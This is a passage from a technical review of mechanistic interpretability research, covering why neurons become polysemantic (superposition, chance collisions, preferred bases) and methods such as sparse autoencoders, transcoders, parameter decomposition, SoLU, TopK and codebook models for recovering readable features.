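The world presumably varies in some ways that are more natural than others, but unlabelled data isn't enough to identify them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem covers data that comes from two or more independent factors, such as the size and brightness of an object in an image. For any such set of factors, there are infinitely many other sets of independent factors with exactly the same distribution, in which each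 new factor depends on every original one. All of these sets generate the same images with the same frequencies, so no method that uses only the images can determine which set is the true one.

The proof constructs the false factors by first replacing each true factor with its percentile, and then with the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve. Together, the factors now form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. The proof then rotates the cloud so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. Finally, it converts the new coordinates back to percentiles, and then to the original scales, which gives factors with the original distribution but a different meaning.

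Suppose an object is at the 90th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness. On a standard bell curve, these percentiles correspond to 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree mixture takes their sum and difference and divides each by 1.41. Both new factors are then 0.91, which is about the 82nd percentile. If the object shrinks to the 50th percentile for size and its brightness stays the same, both new factors drop to the 50th percentile, even though only one true factor has changed.

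Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. They compared six methods. Each method trains a network to compress an image into ten numbers and rebuild the image from them, with various penalties to encourage the numbers to be independent. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers couldn't identify those networks without using the true factors.

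The theorem leaves separation possible in practice, as they acknowledge, but it shows that a successful method needs assumptions about both the model and the data. Some useful assumptions are quite mild. An older result shows that a method can recover independent factors if they mix only by weighted sums and don't follow bell curves. Features that are usually zero are very far from a bell curve, so rotating them leaves traces in the data.

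Ordinary training also differs from the theorem's setting. A classifier is trained on labels for its outputs, and an MLP has a preferred basis, so some solutions are easier to reach than others. But the labels seldom specify the intermediate features, and the preferred basis favours features that are easy to compute with a ReLU, which may not match the concepts a person would name.

### Features that collide by chance

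*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) studied a toy network with at least as many neurons as features, so no feature had to share a neuron. Many neurons became polysemantic anyway.

The network resembles the first model of Elhage and colleagues, but it omits b and adds a penalty on the total size of the activations in the narrow layer. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until a single neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight, represents the feature.

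Sometimes two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. With n features and m neurons, any given pair collides this way with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) of them collide. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, and the final ReLU keeps the features apart, as in the two-feature example above. Both features can then stay, which leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. The experiments matched this estimate fairly well.

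With 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula gives about 250 polysemantic neurons. With 10,000 neurons it still gives about 25, and the expected number falls below one only with more than 250,000 neurons.

The training data contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. A commenter predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, and perhaps vanish, if features sometimes appeared together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together, but agreed that this was worth testing. They also conceded that their penalty isn't common in practice and isn't the main reason that modern networks have a preferred basis.

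Randomness during training could matter as well as randomness at the start. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions the hypothesis that noise such as dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, encourages a network to store features redundantly across several neurons. Those neurons may then become polysemantic.

### Which causes operate in real language models?

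The preferred basis has the most direct support. Bau and colleagues found that rotating a layer of an image network made its units match fewer concepts. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits in Llama's neuron activations than in its MLP outputs, which have no preferred basis. But Chan notes that Szegedy and colleagues' early study of vision models, in 2013, found individual neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

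Superposition is harder to confirm, and Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in a layer without superposition, so finding them doesn't prove that the features overlapped. A convincing test would have to show that a layer holds more separately readable features than it has dimensions, and that the model uses them.

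Indirect evidence points towards superposition. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers tended to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to high-level features. The way models improve with size is another clue. Two random directions in a layer of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so errors caused by interference should be inversely proportional to the layer's width. Shi and colleagues report that fits to language models support this link between error and width, but nobody has established that superposition causes it.

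A neuron can appear to combine unrelated concepts because they share a word, as when it is active for both financial banks and river banks. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that shared words often explain such overlap in language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Measures of superposition that ignore this will be too high.

There is no good estimate of how much of the mixing in language models is due to chance. Lecomte and colleagues asked whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental, and whether the finished network contains enough information to tell. Training the same model from several random starts might help. Pairings that change between runs would be consistent with chance collisions. But superposition could also pair features differently in each run, unless it favoured particular pairings because of how often the features occur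 together. The later version of their paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), ends by calling for measurements of how much performance a network would lose by avoiding polysemantic neurons.

Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity in practice, and admits to having no concrete demonstration of other kinds of polysemanticity in real models. That seems reasonable, because training strongly favours having rare features share neurons, and language has many rare features.

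### What each cause implies for a remedy

If the only problem is rotation, an engineer could fix it in a space such as the residual stream, which can be rotated without changing what the network computes. In an MLP, a rotation would change what the ReLU does, so an engineer can only describe the activations in new coordinates or train the network differently. Either way, the theorem of Locatello and colleagues implies that choosing the right rotation requires labels or assumptions. Research on separating factors usually assumes fewer factors than dimensions, so Chan warns that its methods may solve the easier problem of rotation but not superposition.

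Removing superposition requires a larger hidden layer or fewer features. Elhage and colleagues easily removed it from their toy networks by penalising the total activation of the hidden layer, but the loss rose because the networks stopped representing features below a certain importance. However, they expected that at the point where training settles, a slight change in the amount of superposition, in either direction, should barely affect the loss.

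Elhage and colleagues also hoped that a network might have a regime with no superposition at all, because their models showed sharp transitions. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found no sharp transition. Its networks changed smoothly from mostly monosemantic to mostly polysemantic as features became more frequent, whereas those of Elhage and colleagues changed in the opposite direction. The paper explains the change through compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero signal from a few measurements, which fails when too many entries are non-zero at once. So making features more common, or choosing data where they are, wouldn't reliably produce cleaner neurons.

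Widening a layer reduces superposition but does far less to prevent chance collisions, which can persist until the number of neurons is around the square of the number of features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, but the share of neurons that were monosemantic was highest at one neuron per feature. The penalty that Elhage and colleagues used against superposition may make collisions worse. Lecomte and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to their network, and it pushed each feature onto a single neuron, even if another feature already occupied that neuron.

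They proposed fixing a collision during training. An engineer would duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training. With luck, each copy would take over one of the two features. The researchers reported no test of this idea.

Splitting neurons could also reduce superposition, but a layer with a neuron for every rare feature would be enormous. Elhage and colleagues observed that the computing time such a layer needs depends on how the hardware runs the network. In an ordinary layer, every neuron takes computing time on every token, even if its activation is zero. If only active neurons did, a network could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones and use about the same computing time, since each would be active only when its own feature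 was present.

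## Can readable parts be recovered after a network has been trained?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are very wide layers that researchers train outside a model, purely to study it, instead of widening the model itself. Researchers have used them to find many readable features, but these layers only approximate the model, and the connections between the features can still be misleading. Some newer methods therefore divide up the model's own neurons or weights.

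### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its list of features by trying to rebuild a layer's activations from them. If x is the vector of activations, the version used by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x' = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each number in f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction in the layer. The terms b_e and b_d hold adjustable constants. Training minimises

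|x − x'|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second is a sparsity penalty proportional to each feature's activation, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

The penalty matters because a long list can usually reproduce the same activations in many ways. In the earlier example, three features lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. If only the second is active, at 0.8, the autoencoder could reproduce the point with the list (0, 0.8, 0). But the three directions add up to zero, so (1, 1.8, 1) would give the same point. The penalty favours the first list because its total is smaller.

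Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. According to Anthropic's summary, a human evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons. Features were also more consistent than neurons between this transformer and a second one trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

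A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation as well as describe what the layer contains. A researcher can work out how strongly one feature feeds a later one by comparing the direction the first writes to the residual stream with the direction the second reads.

In 2025 Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using transcoders whose features can write to several layers. The researchers drew a separate graph of active features for each prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the purpose was to avoid misleading connections between features that are never active together. So circuit tracing explains particular answers but doesn't describe the model in a way that holds on every input.

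### Are they the model's own features?

The rebuilt activations always contain some error, which can make the network perform much worse. One OpenAI autoencoder had 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when its rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

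The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for. With 512 features, the autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues see this "feature splitting" as a change of resolution, in which a longer list separates similar features that a shorter list groups together. The third base64 feature supports their view, since it revealed a distinction they had not thought to look for. If they are right, no particular list of features is the model's list of concepts.

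Another problem, called absorption, is harder to defend. Suppose one feature detects words that begin with L and another detects the word "lion". If the "lion" feature also carries the information that the word begins with L, the L feature can stay inactive on "lion", so the autoencoder uses one fewer active feature. An engineer who relied on the L feature would miss that word without warning. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, and found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders. The sparsity penalty therefore seems to cause some of the failures it was meant to fix. A later design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, appears to reduce absorption substantially.

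High interpretability scores don't show that the features are real either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of them with random weights. A language model was used to describe each feature, and then to predict from the description whether highlighted tokens activated it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance.

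The features differed, however. In the random networks, most features in both early and late layers responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature for a single token is easy to describe, and a random network preserves enough of its input for an autoencoder to find one. Such a feature can therefore score as well as one that reflects something the model has learned.

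In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model but randomised part of the autoencoder, fixing either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Fully trained autoencoders may still have found better features, but these tests provide little evidence that they did.

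### Are the features useful?

Features may be useful even if they aren't the model's true concepts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests to a Gemma model. They compared a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of a layer's activations, with classifiers that used only a few autoencoder features. They expected the feature-based classifiers to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

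On new datasets with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the feature-based classifiers instead did worse than the linear probe, which scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The features did help to find a flaw in the training data: only the harmless examples contained questions. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve performance.

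The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this failed application and several others. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, towards methods that the team can test on concrete safety problems.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the harmful-request experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better. Marks thought a more promising use was to correct a model when no data isolates the problem. For example, a classifier might guess people's professions from their biographies partly by their gender. A researcher who can recognise the gender features can switch them off, without needing data in which gender and profession are uncorrelated. Marks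 conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes it a weaker demonstration. The DeepMind team became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won its test. Marks largely agreed that autoencoders, like clustering, are a way to make partial sense of activations rather than to find the model's true directions. That makes them useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for showing that nothing is hidden.

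Some comparisons favour autoencoders. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well each unit's activations separate the classes in a labelled dataset, such as nouns and verbs. A score of 1 means the classes don't overlap. For parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.343 for the model's own units, 0.539 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.600 for one with about 65,000. They also tried to remove one concept while leaving the others intact. When they weakened each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept, autoencoder features gave more precise results than the model's units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched units or features off entirely, features gave more precise results in only 19 of 40.

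However, this comparison favours the autoencoders because it counts individual numbers in the residual stream as the model's "neurons". Arora and colleagues found MLP neurons to be a much stronger baseline.

### Why clean features can have messy connections

Even if every feature had a perfectly clear meaning, the features would still have to communicate through the residual stream. If one feature writes along direction a and a later one reads along direction b, the strength of their direct connection is the overlap of a and b. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the model never stores it as a separate number. When thousands of features share a stream with a few hundred dimensions, some unrelated pairs overlap a lot. The resulting connections are the interference weights that Elhage and colleagues found in toy networks.

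Turner and colleagues looked for readable parts in a small language model with one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back separately, so that the output still matched the original model's. They then wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

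For example, after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection doesn't help the model, which still predicts correctly because its other parts outweigh the connection's effect.

To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions. For a weight w from a unit with activation s to an output token with predicted probability p, they estimate it as

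effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

If the model already gives a token a probability p near zero, p(1 − p) is also close to zero and even a large weight has little effect. All else being equal, a weight towards a token with a probability of 30% is about 2,000 times as effective as one towards a token with a probability of 0.01%. The second measure, helpfulness, is how much removing the weight raises the loss. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

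The size of a weight was an unreliable guide to whether it was helpful or easy to understand. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were both. For a feature that responds to line breaks, the important inputs were negative weights that stopped it from responding to other tokens. Its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, which suggested that it tracked position, but position reached it by two routes that nearly cancelled out. The most effective weights were a better guide, since they were overwhelmingly helpful.

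Many of the 331 million weights do almost nothing. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), which means the model gave the correct next token roughly 1% less probability. Removing 85% raised the loss by just under 0.1 nats, or up to about 10% less probability, but that still leaves about 50 million weights. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse.

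A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't help much, because so many of them are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, although some of these reductions were too small to distinguish from zero. The most helpful 2.43% provided 90% of the total benefit in the sample. In the whole model, that share would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters.

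Turner and colleagues blame their choice of units. The same computation might need far fewer connections with different units, such as tokens grouped by language or part of speech. Their transcoder also still had several polysemantic features. So a compact description may exist, but removing interference from their description was not enough to find it.

### Dividing the network itself

Some researchers split the network's own neurons instead of using a separate approximation. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this in vision models without changing the output. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate the neuron most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation. It groups patches with similar contributions, then creates one subunit per group and divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits.

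As an invented example, suppose a neuron responds to both dogs and violins because it computes

2 × fur + 3 × strings + 1 × brightness

The method could split a neuron into a dog subunit that computes 2 × fur + 0.5 × brightness and a violin subunit that computes 3 × strings + 0.5 × brightness. The two subunits always add up to the neuron's original sum. An earlier method for image networks also split neurons exactly, but it needed labelled concepts.

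Splitting the neurons in DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, made the images that most activate each unit more alike. Their similarity score rose from 36.2 to 64.9, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The best-scoring sparse autoencoder reached 56.9 but reduced accuracy to 82.9%. Another sparse autoencoder kept nearly all the accuracy but scored only 22.6.

However, the next layer still receives only the sum of the subunits, so the network still mixes dogs with violins. The subunits explain why a neuron responded, and engineers can intervene on them. In one test, Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits for a concept such as cake before adding them up, which removed the concept from image captions and damaged the rest less than several alternatives did. But subunits of different neurons can represent the same concept, and many are active at once, some with negative values.

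Parameter decomposition splits weight matrices instead of neurons. Researchers introduced two versions in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a small language model in 2026. They write each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. The remainder, Δ, makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is for each token. Training then weakens or removes the unimportant pieces in many combinations and penalises any change in the model's output. Some combinations are random, and others are chosen by an adversary to change the output as much as possible. A further penalty keeps the number of important pieces low.

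Testing combinations of pieces prevents some false explanations. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, so both would appear unimportant in a simpler test. Removing only one changes the output, so this method has to count both. The same rule discourages feature splitting, because near-copies of a piece would have too large a combined effect when several were on together. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

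The main experiment used a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and a typical token needed 205 of them. It also covered attention, which had been hard to break down with most earlier methods. Attention layers consist of several "heads" that work in parallel, and many pieces spanned all of them. Removing one such piece greatly reduced tokens' attention to the text just before them.

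With every piece switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces on, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. The claim that the other pieces are unimportant is also fragile. When an adversary searched for a harmful combination of them, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable, but with a divergence this large, the explanation could well be wrong.

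Pieces can also be polysemantic. In some decompositions, a single piece was involved in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was positive or negative. Turner and colleagues add that pieces in different layers still communicate through the residual stream, so they will have interference weights too.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, aim directly at having fewer connections. They approximate each matrix as

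W ≈ AB

where A and B consist mostly of zeros. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses the non-zero entries to keep the matrix's output accurate on sample text. For one matrix in GPT-2 Small, it needed a few thousand tokens of text to become accurate, compared with about a million for transcoders and a version of parameter decomposition. At the same accuracy, its circuits for four tasks had far fewer connections. Exact factorisations without the zeros needed more connections, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not merely from splitting the matrix in two.

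A circuit with few connections can still have units without clear meanings. Yan and colleagues examined six of the highest-ranked units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax and names. The researchers warn against assuming that each unit is independent or monosemantic.

Errors also accumulate as the method replaces more of the model. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90. Retraining the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model that Yan and colleagues trained with sparse weights from the start. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model, but it also relied on GPT-2's original training. However, the retraining optimised the network to predict text, not to match GPT-2, so the network may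 no longer compute its answers the way GPT-2 does.

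## Do neurons gain single meanings when few may be active at once?

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations using only a few active features at a time. To avoid needing a separate approximation, several groups have instead restricted how many of the network's own neurons can be active at once during training. A feature spread over fifty neurons requires all fifty to be active whenever it is present, so allowing only a few active neurons favours giving each feature its own neuron.

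### Neurons that suppress one another

In an ordinary MLP, the fixed function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with one that makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of weighted sums for the whole layer. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides the results by their total, so the resulting fractions add up to 1. SoLU multiplies each neuron's sum by its fraction, and one neuron's fraction can rise only if others fall. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). SoLU also shrinks a feature more when it is spread across several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU preserves 95% of the first one's length and only 25% of the second's.

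With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers removed this penalty at every size they tried, up to 50 billion parameters, by adding layer normalisation after the new function. Layer normalisation rescales a list of activations to a standard spread.

To test whether the neurons had become clearer, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model each came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. In a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU, the percentage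 was about halfway between those for the two kinds of model.

The normalisation probably let the model keep features spread over many neurons despite the restriction. SoLU shrinks the whole pattern of such a feature, but normalisation can scale it back up. Normalisation also cancels the division inside the softmax, so replacing SoLU with x · eˣ would give the same outputs.

One of the researchers looked for this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that small activations carried other features. Someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation could miss those features and think they understood the layer.

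Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many more features than before. But they later became more pessimistic about their test. The test covers only strong activations, and a design that makes those cleaner may leave the weak ones as mixed as before.

### Equally good solutions with different neurons

Training may also be able to reach several equally good solutions, some with more single-meaning neurons than others. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger found this in a small network that had to recover 512 features that had been randomly mixed into only 64 numbers. The network had 1,024 neurons, and an average of eight features were present at a time. The researchers counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its response when they presented each feature alone.

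They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. All the networks reached the same loss. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, so a negative one keeps the neuron off unless its input is strong. This is useful because a weak input is probably interference from other features. The researchers therefore tried starting every bias near −1, which kept all the neurons off. Gradient descent can't improve a network in that state, so they also made the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning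 rate, and their loss was similar to that of networks without the change. A penalty on total activation could achieve about the same, but only at the right strength. Too strong a penalty raised the loss, and too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons.

Extra neurons helped as well. Starting with negative biases made performance slightly worse in layers with 256 to 512 neurons, but slightly better in layers with more than 512, which had more than one neuron per feature. The researchers tentatively concluded that polysemanticity is a network's response to having too few neurons for its task.

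Even the cleanest networks kept some polysemantic neurons, usually about as many as there were numbers in the input (65 for an input of 64 numbers). Together, these neurons slightly raised the output for every feature in proportion to how strongly it seemed to be present, which allowed for the chance that a weak signal was real.

The method is fragile. It works only if the biases shrink slowly compared with how fast the network learns, and on a harder task, computing absolute values, negative starting biases were not enough by themselves. The right speed might be hard to find for a language model, which learns common patterns long before rare ones. The researchers did not test the method on a language model.

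### Why a neuron may have several meanings even without superposition

That toy network minimised squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Bricken and colleagues argue that this difference matters. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so no feature could be a pattern across several neurons. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still had no single clear meaning.

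They explain this with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The data has four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. Suppose first that all four are equally common. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

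The result depends on the loss and on how common the features are:

| The neuron is on for | Cross-entropy, equal frequencies | Squared error, equal frequencies | Cross-entropy, A present 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

With squared error, the two neurons are equally good. With cross-entropy, an on-or-off neuron is most informative when it is on about half the time. If A is present 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, a neuron for A alone is on 70% of the time and a neuron for A and B is on 80% of the time, so the monosemantic neuron is more informative.

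Most features of language are rare, which favours sharing neurons between features. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common features and 100 neurons, of which exactly one is on at any time. If each neuron covers ten features, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If 99 neurons cover one feature each and the last covers the other 901, the loss is 0.901 × ln 901, or about 6.1. With 1,000 neurons, every feature could have its own and the loss would be zero, so the argument for sharing depends on there being more features than neurons.

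It also doesn't imply that features that share a neuron will be unrelated. In these examples every token is different, so it makes no difference which features the network groups together. In real text, similar contexts tend to have similar continuations, so a network loses less by grouping the features for similar contexts. Some shared neurons might then stand for broad concepts, such as legal writing in general, instead of arbitrary mixtures.

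Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot give every neuron in a language model a single meaning, so they trained sparse autoencoders with squared error instead. Their conclusion seems right for a layer with far fewer neurons than features, but it leaves open how close a very wide layer could come to one meaning per neuron.

### Language models with a hard limit

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built such a layer. Each MLP in their five-layer language model has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight largest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. Unlike SoLU, this leaves no small activations outside the top eight for a later step to restore. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

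They tested 100 random neurons using automatically generated descriptions, much as Heap and colleagues tested autoencoder features. A language model given only a neuron's description sorted new examples into active and inactive with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.7% for an ordinary model with equally wide layers, so width alone does not explain the improvement. However, most of the active examples activated the neuron strongly, so this test too could miss other meanings at weaker activations.

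The neurons also formed small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 MLP neurons left on, it kept 95% of that probability. Of 15 further prompts, 14 had a circuit that reached 95% with at most 50 neurons, and the median circuit had 12. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama had to work across many sentences.

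An ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per layer performed as well as this one, so the clearer neurons required a layer eight times as wide. The researchers also compressed one of the sparse layers into an ordinary dense layer, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. This fits the idea that neurons share features when a layer has too few neurons to represent each feature separately. But children's stories probably contain far fewer features than the text that commercial models learn from, and nobody knows how wide a layer those models would need.

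In a larger experiment, *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. In all but the last two layers, it kept only 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in the vector that passes to the next layer. Each number then responded to a narrower range of tokens, typically scoring 6–7 on the paper's measure of spread, compared with roughly 8–9.5 in ordinary models. Raising a single number could also make the model write about work.

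A neuron can respond to a narrow range of tokens without having a single meaning. One that responded only to "cat" and "Tuesday" would have a very low score, while one that detected sarcasm would have a high one. The limit also reduced performance more than the researchers' summary suggests. They write that it "does not materially degrade" performance, but in the largest model, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions.

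A hard limit can also save computation, since a network could skip its inactive neurons. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) uses a small gating network to pick a few neurons from a very large pool, in several parallel groups. In the biggest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the MLP parameters. At sizes up to 4 billion parameters, models with this design predicted text as well as or better than several alternatives that used the same amount of computation, although current hardware may not run them any faster.

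The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and concerns the sets of neurons that the gate picks together. For example, the model used similar sets for different characters' names, and similar sets for "dog" and other animals. The sets are therefore somewhat interpretable, but each neuron in a set for animals could also serve many other purposes.

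### Codes that are either on or off

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, avoid weak activations altogether. They take a trained model and add a long list of vectors, called codes, at each layer. They replace the layer's activations with the sum of the few codes that match them best, and train the codes and the model further with this replacement in place. A code is either on or off, so it can't have one meaning when strongly active and another when weakly active.

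They first tested this on data with known features, generated by an artificial system that moves at random among 100 states, each written as two digits. Their small transformer had only 128 neurons in each MLP layer, but it learned separate codes for the states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit. When they used codes to detect states, 97.1% of the detections were correct on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing one state's code with another's in the MLP layers made the model predict as if the system were in the other state.

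However, this model could use only one code at a time in each place, and only 64% of the moves it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 96%, but a description with 128 active codes is harder to read.

The largest model they tried had 410 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia articles. With eight codes active in each attention head, it predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. When the researchers switched on only football codes in some of the heads, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. Codes also detected simple text patterns much more precisely than neurons did, but the researchers had chosen codes that already looked interpretable. Gao and colleagues consider it an open question how the method would behave in larger models.

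### Separate neurons for each category

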